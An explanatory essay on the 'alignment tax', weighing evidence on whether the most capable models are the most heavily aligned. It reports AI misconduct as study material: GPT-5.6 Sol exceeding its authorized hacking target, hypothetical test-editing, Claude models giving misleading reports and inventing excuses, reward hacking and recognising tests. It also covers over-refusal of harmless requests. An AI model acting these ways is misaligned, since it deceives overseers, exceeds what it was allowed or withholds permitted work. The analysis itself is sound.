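# Why the most capable AI models tend to be the most heavily aligned, and whether control over a model costs capability

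## The claim, and what "capable", "aligned" and "controllable" mean

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large amount of it. Companies turn these models into assistants that answer questions, write software and operate other programs. An assistant's capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can complete. Its alignment is how closely its behavior matches what the people responsible for it intend, which includes following instructions correctly and refusing to help someone build a bomb.

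In 2026, the strongest AI models generally come from the companies that have done most to shape and restrict their models' behaviour, and someone who wants a model they can alter or run freely usually has to accept a weaker one. This claim has two parts, one about alignment and one about the user's freedom, and either could be true without the other. Capability and alignment don't have to go together, and researchers have long worried that training a model in what to refuse might make it less capable.

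OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 3, 2026 launch announcement for its new flagship model, calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", which is the first half of the claim. For intelligence, OpenAI listed results such as 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. For alignment, it listed tests such as a batch of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, on which Astra scored 2.4% (lower is better), against 22.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 9.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The second half of the claim also appears in the announcement, which says that Astra refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations that a security flaw is real) and that extra safety checks can pause or stop legitimate work.

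Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, reported the claim as the company's description of its own product, which is the safest way to read it. Even OpenAI's own figures don't fully support "most intelligent", since Fable 5.1 scored higher on one general index of ability.

In April, Anthropic had made a similar pair of statements about Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026), which reports how Anthropic tested it, describes it as both the company's most capable model and its best-aligned "by essentially all available measures". Anthropic declined to put the model on general sale, largely because it was so good at breaking into software. A blog post from the same spring, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), makes the general claim that as models become more capable "they are also more aligned", though not by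 enough to match the higher stakes.

The claim describes a tendency, and there are exceptions. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 and found its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

### How a model is made, and where alignment enters

Most companies keep their training recipes private, so the clearest view comes from Olmo 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published the whole training process. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the stages in order, and the big commercial models appear to go through roughly the same ones.

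Training starts with text prediction. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of nine tenths gives 0.11. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to reduce the average penalty. The Olmo team split this work into a main run, a shorter run on selected material and an extension to longer documents. The result is a base model, which has most of the knowledge the finished assistant will have but doesn't reliably answer questions. Because it only continues text, it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style.

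Everything after that is post-training, which usually starts with instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as the same next-token training applied to pairs of prompts and good responses. If some of those responses are polite refusals, the model learns to refuse in the same training pass that teaches it to lay out a proof or format a table. Training for behavior and training for skills can overlap a lot. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the Olmo team trained both the "thinking" and the ordinary chat version of the model on worked reasoning examples, because this made the chat version better at mathematics and code without making its answers longer.

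In preference training, a person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a scoring model to predict these choices, then trains the assistant to get high scores from it. A newer method, direct preference optimization, needs no scoring model. It raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the assistant from before this stage. Preference training is well suited to teaching tact, caution and honesty because a grader can mark down a rude or reckless response even when all its facts are right.

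Reinforcement learning on tasks scores the model's attempts at a problem with a fixed rule instead of a judge, and each attempt earns one point or none. This stage aims to make the model more capable in mathematics and programming. It can also damage alignment, even though it seems unrelated to values, because the rule rewards anything that passes the check, including cheating (usually called reward hacking). It doesn't have to follow the other stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined a version of Olmo 3 that went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning, with no instruction tuning. The same study covers Apertus, another open model, whose makers did reinforcement learning before preference training and added a separate alignment stage at the end. Because the order varies, so does the point where alignment could be said to begin.

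The last layer consists of programs outside the model that read the user's requests and the model's actions, and block or pause what looks dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes monitoring all the model's external work with tools, which takes significant computing power. It also describes a more cautious refusal boundary for users the company has flagged as high-risk, but this boundary is trained into the model itself. External monitors don't change the model's weights, so they cannot make it less capable, though they can reduce what a customer gets out of it.

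In the same document, OpenAI credits Astra's alignment to changes across nearly the whole training pipeline, from the mix of pre-training text to the grading in reinforcement learning. In its account of Mythos Preview, Anthropic emphasises post-training meant to bring the model's behaviour into line with a written constitution. Anthropic also kept a "helpful only" version without safeguards and used it in some of its risk tests. Such models are important to the question because they come closest to showing what a heavily aligned model would be like without the refusals.

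### Whose control?

"Control" has two meanings in this debate, and they often point in opposite directions. Developer control is how reliably a model behaves as its maker intends. User control is how far the person using it can direct it, modify it, retrain it or run it in private. "Controllability", with nothing added, will mean user control. (OpenAI's safety documents use the word for something else again, the model's ability to steer its own written reasoning.)

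A hospital's security engineer finds a possible vulnerability in the hospital's own server and wants a small working exploit to convince management. Astra, as launched, refuses. Developer control is high because the model is doing what OpenAI wants, and user control is low because the engineer can do little to change that. If the same engineer downloads a base model instead, they can retrain it on anything and no company can interfere. User control is then about as high as it can be and developer control is gone, but the model may not be able to write a working exploit.

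The controls that customers of closed models get mostly narrow what the model does. OpenAI's second announcement titled *GPT-6 Astra*, aimed at businesses, describes how administrators can set which websites and desktop applications the model may use, what it may upload or download, and when it must ask for approval. Customers who want looser restrictions have to go through the company. OpenAI, for example, planned to offer less restrictive cybersecurity safeguards through its Daybreak programme. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes similar limits at Anthropic, which switches users to the weaker Opus 4.8 for a broad range of biology questions, uses countermeasures to hinder rivals who want help with advanced machine learning, and requires anyone who uses Fable to accept 30 days of data retention.

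### Effort and result

"Heavily aligned" describes how much training and filtering went into aligning a model, not how well aligned it is. A company could spend heavily on teaching a model to refuse, and the model could have an excellent refusal rate but still be poorly aligned. It might decline to explain how to kill a frozen process on a laptop because the request contains the word "kill". Given a programming task with no solution, it might quietly edit the tests until they pass.

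Something close to this happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had put through its usual safety work. OpenAI switched off the outer safeguards and gave the model a difficult or impossible hacking task, and Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of runs. Astra did so in none.

People disagree about whether a zero like that shows good alignment or an ability to recognise tests. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the scenario was easy to recognise as a test and that the gains were smaller in more realistic settings. OpenAI's system card for Astra lists the model's awareness of being evaluated among the limitations of its results. Writing about Anthropic's model in *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz made the general point that looking highly aligned and being highly aligned are "related but very distinct things", and that a capable enough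 model has both the incentive and the means to look aligned.

Good alignment is also different from low risk. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, another LessWrong post, reproduces Anthropic's judgement that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model and also likely posed "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because the skilled guide gets hired for the hard climbs. The Institute for Security and Technology quotes this comparison at length in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

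### Four things to build on

People who use a language model, or build a product on one, choose among four starting points, or substrates. A closed model runs on its maker's computers, and users reach it through an app or an API. An open-weight chat model has been through post-training like a closed one, but anyone can download its weights. A base model is the raw text predictor before post-training. The makers of Gemma, Qwen, Olmo and Apertus all publish theirs. An uncensored derivative is an open-weight model that a third party has altered so that it rarely refuses requests.

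| Substrate | What the user can change | What the user cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | The written instructions; the tools and sites it may use; when it must ask for approval | The weights, beyond any retraining the company sells; the core refusals; the company's filters; the date on which the company replaces the model |
| Open-weight chat model | All of the instructions and tools; the weights, by further training; the filters; where it runs and who sees the data | How much its maker spent on training it; what text it learned from |
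| Base model | The same, and its whole manner of answering, which the user must supply | The limits of its pretraining; the absence of skills that its maker adds only in post-training |
| Uncensored derivative | The same as for an open-weight chat model, with most refusals already gone | The limits of the parent model; whatever the alteration damaged along the way |

Options further down the table give more freedom from the maker's choices. The table doesn't show that the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by some months. Practical freedom also takes skill and hardware. Owning the weights of a very large model gives little control to someone who can't afford to run or retrain it. A base model is also awkward to use without post-training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) left completely unprompted models out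 of their trials with human judges because they expected such models to lose the format of the conversation.

### Where the "alignment tax" comes from

The idea that alignment has a downside predates today's chatbots. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry points to a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, titled "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time". Wiktionary traces the phrase "alignment tax" to an August 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano. In the talk, Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as the cost "that I incur if I insist on alignment".

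Christiano's *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), the published version of the talk, separates intent alignment, meaning that a system is trying to do what people want, from competence, meaning that it does so well. The alignment tax is the gap between the most competent system we could have and the most competent one that is also trying to do what people want. LessWrong's *Alignment tax* entry gives his two responses, which are to persuade companies and governments to accept the tax or to do research that reduces it. The entry also describes the worst case, a "max tax", in which aligning a system destroys all its usefulness.

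Askell and colleagues, then at Anthropic, measured the alignment tax. They defined an aligned model as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless", and their intervention was very light. They placed a prompt of about 4,600 words before the model's input, made up of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant behaves well. They ran the same tests with and without the prompt on models from 13 million to 52 billion weights. On two programming tests, the small models did clearly worse with the prompt, seemingly because it confused them, while the 13-billion and 52-billion models did better. On a word-prediction test called Lambada, models of every size did slightly worse. They headed these results "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", so the possibility of a negative tax goes back to the first measurements. They also warned that heavier interventions might well reduce performance.

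A few months later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind the first instruction-following GPT models, argued that developers might never adopt a technique with a high alignment tax, and that such a tax would give them a reason to leave strong models unaligned. Some recent work uses the term "safety tax" instead. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the reasoning ability a model loses in safety training, and credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of the subject.

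If a model solves 60 out of 100 problems before alignment and 57 after, the tax is three points. If it solves 63 after, the tax is minus three points. One can also measure the tax in computing power. An aligned model that needs two attempts to match what the unaligned model did in one has a tax of 100%.

It is hard to choose which earlier model to compare against when measuring how alignment affects capability. Comparing the finished assistant with its base model counts all of post-training as alignment, including practice in mathematics and code. If the comparison is with a helpful-only version instead, it isolates the effect of refusals and leaves out whatever capability instruction tuning added or removed. Both results are called the alignment tax, and they can differ in sign.

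### Five explanations and what each predicts

If the strongest models are also the most heavily aligned, there are at least five possible reasons, and several may be true together. The first three are compatible with a real alignment tax, since a company with a large enough lead could lose some capability to alignment and still have the strongest model.

Money and computing power may explain both capability and alignment. A company that can afford the largest training runs can also afford safety staff, graders and monitoring. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Astra was trained in OpenAI's largest run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, and that other models did a significant part of the supervising. If this explanation is right, the link between capability and alignment should be weaker among models that cost about the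 same to train. A rich developer that neglected safety would still have a stronger model than a poor one that worked hard on it, and removing a model's alignment would change its capability very little in either direction.

Commercial demand may also explain why the most capable models tend to be the most heavily aligned. Businesses pay for models that won't embarrass them, and that revenue funds the next model. OpenAI sells Astra to companies partly by reporting that it produced unintended outcomes, such as leaking confidential data or deleting files, 89% less often than Sol in hard office scenarios. If customers drive the pattern, we would expect developers to restrict models most where a mistake would lose sales or bring a lawsuit, whether or not the subject poses a wider danger. We would also expect them to loosen restrictions for trusted buyers, and developers with nothing to sell to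 restrict their models less.

Greater capability may also lead developers to add safeguards. A model that cannot find security flaws needs no rule about exploits. OpenAI strengthened Astra's protections after the model reached "Critical", a cybersecurity threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for similar reasons, though it notes that its formal policy did not require this. If capability leads to safeguards, we would expect restrictions to arrive in steps as models cross thresholds, to cover a few dangerous subjects, especially cybersecurity and biology, and to be fewer on weaker models from the same company. Fable's biology questions are passed to Opus 4.8, which fits this pattern fairly well.

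The same training may improve both alignment and capability. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues for seeking out techniques that do this, so that developers who only want the most capable model would adopt them too. Of the five accounts, this one makes the strongest prediction: aligning a model should make it better at ordinary work, and a developer who skips alignment should fall behind others who spend the same amount. In a weaker version, capability helps alignment but not the reverse. *Smarter models lie less*, a post about a correlation between honesty scores and ability, suggests as its hopeful reading that alignment techniques work better on smarter models. If so, the same techniques should produce better behaviour as models grow, but leaving them out should not reduce capability.

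Finally, the correlation may come from flawed measurements. The 2024 paper *Safetywashing* compared safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models and found that scores on many of the benchmarks rise with capability and training compute, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. Askell and colleagues had already acknowledged that they did not try to separate alignment from capability, and that their honesty questions partly tested what a model knew. Stronger models may also be better at recognizing tests. If these problems explain most of the correlation, it should shrink once researchers subtract general ability from the safety scores, and shrink again when the models cannot tell they are being tested. Flawed measurements would weaken claims that a model is well aligned, such as OpenAI's about Astra, far more than the observation that strong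 models get a lot of alignment work, which is based on what companies do rather than on benchmarks.

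## Theory: when alignment should cost capability and when it should add to it

The main theoretical reason to expect an alignment tax, meaning a loss of capability from alignment training, is that a language model uses the same weights for good behaviour as for its other tasks. Weights that help it finish a proof also help it translate a letter and decide whether to answer a question about poisons, so training that changes them for one purpose can disturb the others. The main reason to expect alignment training to add capability is that an assistant is only useful if it understands what people want from it, and training it to do that should improve both its behaviour and its work.

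### The forgetting argument

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old skill when a neural network trains on a new one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, trace part of the alignment tax to it. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that would reduce the current error fastest. The effect of a safety training step on a model's mathematical ability depends on how its direction compares with the direction mathematics training would take.

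In a hypothetical model with only two weights, training for mathematics raises the first weight and leaves the second unchanged, which is the direction (1, 0). Safety training lowers the first by half as much and raises the second, which is (−0.5, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives −0.5, and the negative sign means that safety training makes the mathematics worse. A step one tenth as long as the safety direction changes mathematics by −0.05 and safety by +0.125. If the conflicting part of the step is removed, only the second weight moves. Mathematics then stays the same, and safety still improves by 0.1, four fifths as much. Sun and colleagues built a training method on removing the conflicting part, and other researchers use similar methods called null-space training.

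If the safety direction had been (0.5, 1), each safety step would have improved the model's mathematics too. Shared weights explain why one kind of training affects another, but not whether the effect is harmful.

Sun and colleagues attribute the tax partly to forgetting, but also to badly chosen data, poorly calibrated refusals and oversensitive benchmarks. A model that refuses to answer a chemistry exam question loses marks without having forgotten any chemistry. *AgentAlign* (2025), on safety training for models that carry out tasks with tools, gives an example of how refusals can lower scores. The training data mixed harmful requests, which the model should refuse, with harmless ones, which it should carry out. When the researchers removed the harmless ones, the model's score on harmless tasks fell from 64.2% to around 35%, and it refused more of them. A benchmark would record the whole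 drop as lost capability, though at least some of it came from refusals.

Forgetting can also affect alignment, as when training on a new skill weakens a model's refusals. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case mathematically and relates the trade-off to how similar the two datasets are and how much their contexts overlap. If that's right, the capability lost to alignment isn't fixed, and two developers' models could lose very different amounts of it while reaching the same refusal rate.

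Alignment can also narrow the range of answers a model gives without removing any particular skill. Suppose 60% of people would accept an offer and 40% would turn it down. A base model that has learned this will give each answer about as often as people do. Preference training rewards whichever answer the graders like better, so the aligned model may accept every time. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) treats this narrowing as a built-in feature of the usual reinforcement learning method. It could make a model much worse at predicting what a crowd will do, though it shouldn't hurt on an exam where each question has one right answer.

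### Young's geometry

In most research, the alignment tax is the difference between two benchmark scores. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a geometric definition that could in principle let a developer predict the tax before doing any alignment training.

A model turns the text it processes into an internal representation, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers that act as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. Young assumes that one direction in this space corresponds to safety and that each capability has its own direction. Alignment training pushes the point, but only up to a maximum distance, because developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from how it was before the training. The gain in safety is the part of the push that lies along the safety direction, and each capability changes by the part that lies along its own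 direction.

The safety direction can be pictured as an arrow of length 1, and the "capability subspace", which contains all the capability directions, as a floor. The tax rate is the squared length of the shadow the arrow casts on the floor under a light directly overhead. It is 0 when the arrow stands upright and 1 when it lies flat. With only one capability, the rate is the squared cosine of the angle between the safety direction and the capability direction.

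Young then derives the trade-off frontier, the largest safety gain S available for each change in capability C:

S = C × cos α + sin α × √(B² − C²)

Here α is the angle between the two directions, and B is the maximum length of the push, which the table sets to 1. The first three rows use angles of 90, 60 and 30 degrees, and the last two use angles greater than 90 degrees.

| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain if capability must not change | Capability change if training pushes straight towards safety |
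|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.50 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.87 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.50 |
| 150° | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.87 |

At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so the rate is 0.25. If a developer keeps capability unchanged, C is zero and the safety gain is sin 60°, or 0.87. At 30 degrees, the gain is only half of what is possible.

The last column shows that "tax rate" is a misleading name. Young describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any safety gain requires a loss of capability. But at an angle of zero, where the rate is 1, the formula becomes S = C, so safety and capability rise by the same amount. A push straight towards safety reduces capability only when the angle is greater than 90 degrees. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so 60 and 120 degrees get the same rate even though the push raises capability at 60 degrees and lowers it at 120. Young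 does cover the case where both rise, in a corollary on "negative tax". Treating small angles as a conflict makes sense if the "safety direction" points towards dangerous content that training is supposed to remove, such as knowledge of how to make a poison. The rate is better understood as a measure of entanglement, meaning how hard it is to change safety while leaving capability completely unchanged.

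### What shrinks with scale

A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so it can't give every feature a direction at right angles to all the others, and some unrelated features overlap slightly. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d. A hundred capabilities unrelated to safety would therefore add about 0.1 to the tax rate in a model with 1,000 dimensions, and about 0.01 in one with 10,000. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) supports this part of the theory. It reports that squared overlaps between strongly represented features also shrink in proportion to 1/d.

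Other overlaps come from the subject matter and remain at any model size. Young's example is persuasive writing, which, like manipulation, requires modelling what the reader believes, choosing a framing that moves them, and anticipating objections. If a capability has a built-in overlap of 0.3 with safety, it adds 0.09 to the rate regardless of the model's size.

The theory supports optimists on some tasks and pessimists on others. But the accidental part shrinks only if the number of unrelated capabilities grows more slowly than the number of dimensions, and this may not hold because larger models do pick up more skills.

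Extrapolating from small models can also mislead, because a risk that accounts for little of the alignment effort in a small model can account for most of it in a large one. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) models the effort needed to hold each kind of risk at a fixed level as a power of model size, with a different exponent for each. Suppose one risk takes effort 100 × √N and another takes N × √N, where N is size relative to some small starting model. At N = 1, the first makes up 99% of the total, which seems to grow slowly. At N = 10,000, the second is a hundred times larger than the first. Canale proves that fits to small models underestimate growth whenever the total combines power laws with different exponents, but makes no claim about which pattern holds for today's frontier models.

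### What would refute the theory

Young lists several earlier findings that fit the geometry, including the success of null-space training, but does not count them as evidence. That is right, because any theory with an adjustable parameter ranging from full trade-off to complete independence would fit them equally well. The theory's support therefore has to come from predictions.

A fair test would measure the angles first, then train the model and see which skills changed. If the tasks with the most overlap changed no more than the rest, the theory would fail for that model. Testing the scaling claim requires a family of models of different sizes. Under the theory, each task's tax should fall or level off as the dimension grows, so a tax that kept rising would be evidence against it.

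Its first assumption, that safety has a direction at all, could also be wrong. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a direction in five small open models. They recorded how the weights moved during alignment, then trained the models further on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples. Next they removed the part of the new weight changes that lay along the main alignment directions. If those directions were specific to safety, harmfulness should have dropped much more than mathematical skill, but the two fell together. The weight changes from harmful training also overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with those from alignment.

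These results suggest that safety is hard to separate cleanly from the rest of a model, but they are compatible with Young's theory, which allows for heavy entanglement. Most of the experiments also looked at the largest changes in the weights, so they could have missed a single narrow direction in the representation, which refusal may well have. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes studies that traced refusal in particular model families to localised components, but warns that this doesn't mean safety as a whole is a filter added to the model. Young's definition may work for refusal but not for honesty.

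The theory also treats the space as flat, which is accurate only for small pushes. Young acknowledges that a large push may rotate the directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), which covers how further training destroys safety, derives that early damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. Doubling the training would then multiply the damage by about sixteen, and a linear estimate made at the start would miss this growth.

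*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) finds a different curve for steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's representation while it runs. Alignment rises in proportion to the vector's length, while the loss of helpfulness grows with its square. Doubling the length therefore doubles the gain in alignment but quadruples the loss of helpfulness, so steering with a short vector sacrifices less helpfulness for each unit of alignment gained.

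### The argument that alignment adds capability

*The case for a negative alignment tax* notes that GPT-4 is both far more useful and far more aligned than its base model. It argues that the leading companies all adopted RLHF, a technique with roots in safety research, mostly because they couldn't compete without it. It also quotes Anthropic's 2022 finding that RLHF made large models more capable but made models with fewer than about 10 billion weights less capable. Anthropic explained this by saying that aligned behavior is "just another capability", which large models can learn alongside the rest.

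An essay on the blog Off-Policy, *Alignment is capability*, goes further, arguing that nearly every request depends on unstated human values and assumptions, so a model that misses them is less capable. For example, an assistant that deletes the only copy of a user's thesis when asked to tidy a folder has failed at both alignment and the task.

That is convincing for tidying, but alignment and capability agree partly because of how alignment is defined. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that if alignment means doing what the programmer intends, then a chess program that wins more games is both more capable and more aligned. Yet playing strength isn't a safety feature. The argument from understanding people also doesn't cover refusals, because a model that refuses a request for a bomb recipe deliberately doesn't do what its user intends.

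High capability doesn't guarantee honest work, either. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 giving extremely misleading reports on very hard tasks and inventing excuses for stopping early. An honest version would surely be more useful, but benchmarks and training that check only the final answer wouldn't reward that honesty.

The weakest step in the argument is the comparison of GPT-4 with its base model, which treats everything that post-training adds as an effect of alignment. Suppose a base model scores 40 on some set of tasks, a helpful-only version scores 70, and the finished model scores 69. Comparing the finished model with the base model would suggest that alignment added 29 points, while comparing it with the helpful-only version would suggest that refusal training lowered the score by one point.

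A commenter on the post raised this objection and predicted that training for helpfulness without harmlessness would not reduce capability and might increase it. The reply was that RLHF accounts for much of the gap between GPT-4 and its base model, which goes far beyond refusals. That reply is a good defence of RLHF as a whole, but it concedes the point about refusals.

Results from smaller models mostly support the commenter's view. *Tulu 3* (2024), which openly documents a post-training recipe, found that removing the safety examples from instruction tuning left most other skills roughly the same. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that adding as few as 100 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones reduced harmful output without harming general ability, although adding too many made the model overcautious. Neither result suggests that refusals make a model more capable. The best evidence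 that safety training can add capability is *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), in which teaching safety before instruction tuning also improved general performance. But that training connected safety with general reasoning rather than only teaching the model to refuse.

A chat model is more useful than its base model mainly because it follows instructions, and moderate refusal training looks close to neutral. Helpfulness and harmlessness can also conflict. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared scoring models trained on one goal with scoring models trained on both, and those trained on both often did worse. Oddly, the models trained only on harmlessness beat those trained only on helpfulness on tests designed to catch answers that seem helpful but are imprecise, perhaps because learning to be cautious also teaches a model some care about precision.

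Young proposes resolving such conflicts by holding fixed any capability that pulls the two goals in opposite directions. The improvement appears only when each goal's gain is measured as a share of the gain still possible under that restriction, because a restriction can't increase the best gain available in absolute terms. For example, suppose two safety goals are at right angles and have overlaps of +0.5 and −0.5 with some capability. The best equal gain for the two goals is 0.71 of the maximum push whether or not the developer holds that capability fixed.

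Another commenter noted that even if alignment added capability, spending money on it would still be a tax if a company could buy the same capability for less some other way. A third pointed out that alignment research could make AI more useful on average while a safe transformative system remained harder to build than a dangerous one.

### Predictions for a single model

The theories come apart if researchers take one model, train copies of it in different ways and look at more than the average score.

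If forgetting is the main problem, safety training should weaken skills that are missing from the safety data, even on questions the model answers. Mixing ordinary examples back into the training data should reverse much of this damage. If over-refusal is the main problem, almost all of the losses should come from questions the model declines, and its accuracy on the rest should stay about the same.

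Young's theory uses measurements made before training to predict which skills will change most. When training is light, the changes should grow in proportion to the amount of training. The steering result instead suggests that loss grows with the square of the steering strength, so it is almost zero at first and quadruples with each doubling. Narrowing should affect tasks that need variety, such as predicting how a group of people will split, but not tests with a single right answer.

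The strong form of the negative tax predicts that a fully aligned model will beat the same model trained only to be helpful at ordinary work. If the two perform equally well and both beat the base model, instruction following explains the gain. Researchers could learn very little from an average change of zero, because it has several possible explanations. Safety and capability could be orthogonal, the model could be large enough that accidental overlaps between them vanish, or gains on some tasks could cancel losses on others.

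## Experiments: the same model before and after safety training

The most direct way to find out whether safety training reduces capability is to test a model, put it through safety training and test it again. Nothing else changes between the tests, so the training must have caused any difference too large to be chance. Comparing models from different companies can't establish this, because they also differ in size, data and budget. But the result applies only to that model and training method, and a lower score could mean that the model lost knowledge or skills, refused to answer or reached its length limit before finishing.

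### Early results

OpenAI made one of the first such comparisons with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It trained GPT-3, a base model, first on answers written by contractors and then with RLHF. People preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but RLHF lowered scores on several standard language tests. The figures below are for models with 175 billion weights, with a few solved examples in each prompt. Higher scores are better.

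| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with original training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows results with OpenAI's fix, which the company used in the final InstructGPT. During reinforcement learning, the team also trained the model on the kind of text GPT-3 had originally learned from, using eight such examples for every practice episode. The fix was only partial. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and the model with the fix scored 15.2. Most of that decline came before reinforcement learning, since training on the contractors' answers alone had already lowered the score to 15.8.

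OpenAI also tried penalising the model for drifting away from its earlier behaviour. In a small model, even 100 times the usual penalty did not undo the losses on SQuAD and DROP. Training on old material preserved old skills better than the penalty did, as the forgetting argument would predict.

Refusals caused none of this, because OpenAI hadn't trained InstructGPT to refuse. For example, it gave tips when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store.

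Anthropic did train for harmlessness. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues paid people to ask a model for help in some conversations and to provoke it into harmful replies in others, then trained on their judgements of both. On average across seven tests of knowledge and language, small models lost capability and large ones gained it. The team called the small models' losses "severe". The models with 13 and 52 billion weights improved only when the prompt contained no solved examples. When it included a few, they did about as well as before.

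That pattern suggests the training mostly taught the large models to recognise what kind of answer was wanted. A base model can pick this up from a few examples, so the trained model's advantage disappears once the base model has them. Bai and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why models that already specialised in programming got better at it after RLHF on ordinary conversation.

Size can't be the whole explanation. GPT-3 is more than three times as large as Anthropic's biggest model, yet it lost almost four points on HellaSwag when given no examples in the prompt, while Anthropic's larger models improved on the same test. The two companies used different data and somewhat different training methods, and either could explain the different results. Bai and colleagues also warned that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. That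 warning applies to most of the experiments since.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the model's average exam score was nearly the same before and after preference training. A gain in one subject can offset a loss in another, but a large general loss of capability would have lowered the average. The result fits the idea that preference training changes how a model uses what it knows more than how much it knows.

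Other researchers looked for fixes that took less compute. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared a wide range of them and singled out model averaging, which blends the weights from before and after RLHF. If a weight was 0.40 before training and 0.60 after, an equal blend sets it to 0.50. The blended model keeps some of the new behaviour and recovers some of the old skill without further training. The team then improved on this by blending different layers in different proportions, and found that it worked on models with 3 and 7 billion weights.

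### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, became common in 2025. They reopened the question of whether control over a model reduces its capability, because the training that makes them good at mathematics often makes them less safe. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that leading reasoning models often had safety weaknesses at least as bad as those of ordinary models.

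Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much capability a reasoning model loses when safety training is used to restore its safety. Their design has two stages. In the first, a developer trains an ordinary chat model on worked solutions to turn it into a reasoning model. The researchers skipped this stage by downloading three finished reasoning models, all descended from the same 32-billion-weight chat model, Qwen. In the second stage, they trained each one on 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times.

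The safety training used two kinds of example. In DirectRefusal, a dataset built for the study, the model's reasoning is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. SafeChain, a dataset from another group, contains long reasoning about why someone might be asking and what harm could follow.

For capability, they used AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). For safety, they put 1,000 harmful questions to each model and had a separate program judge the answers. These are the results for their main model, s1.1-32B, in per cent:

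| Stage | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

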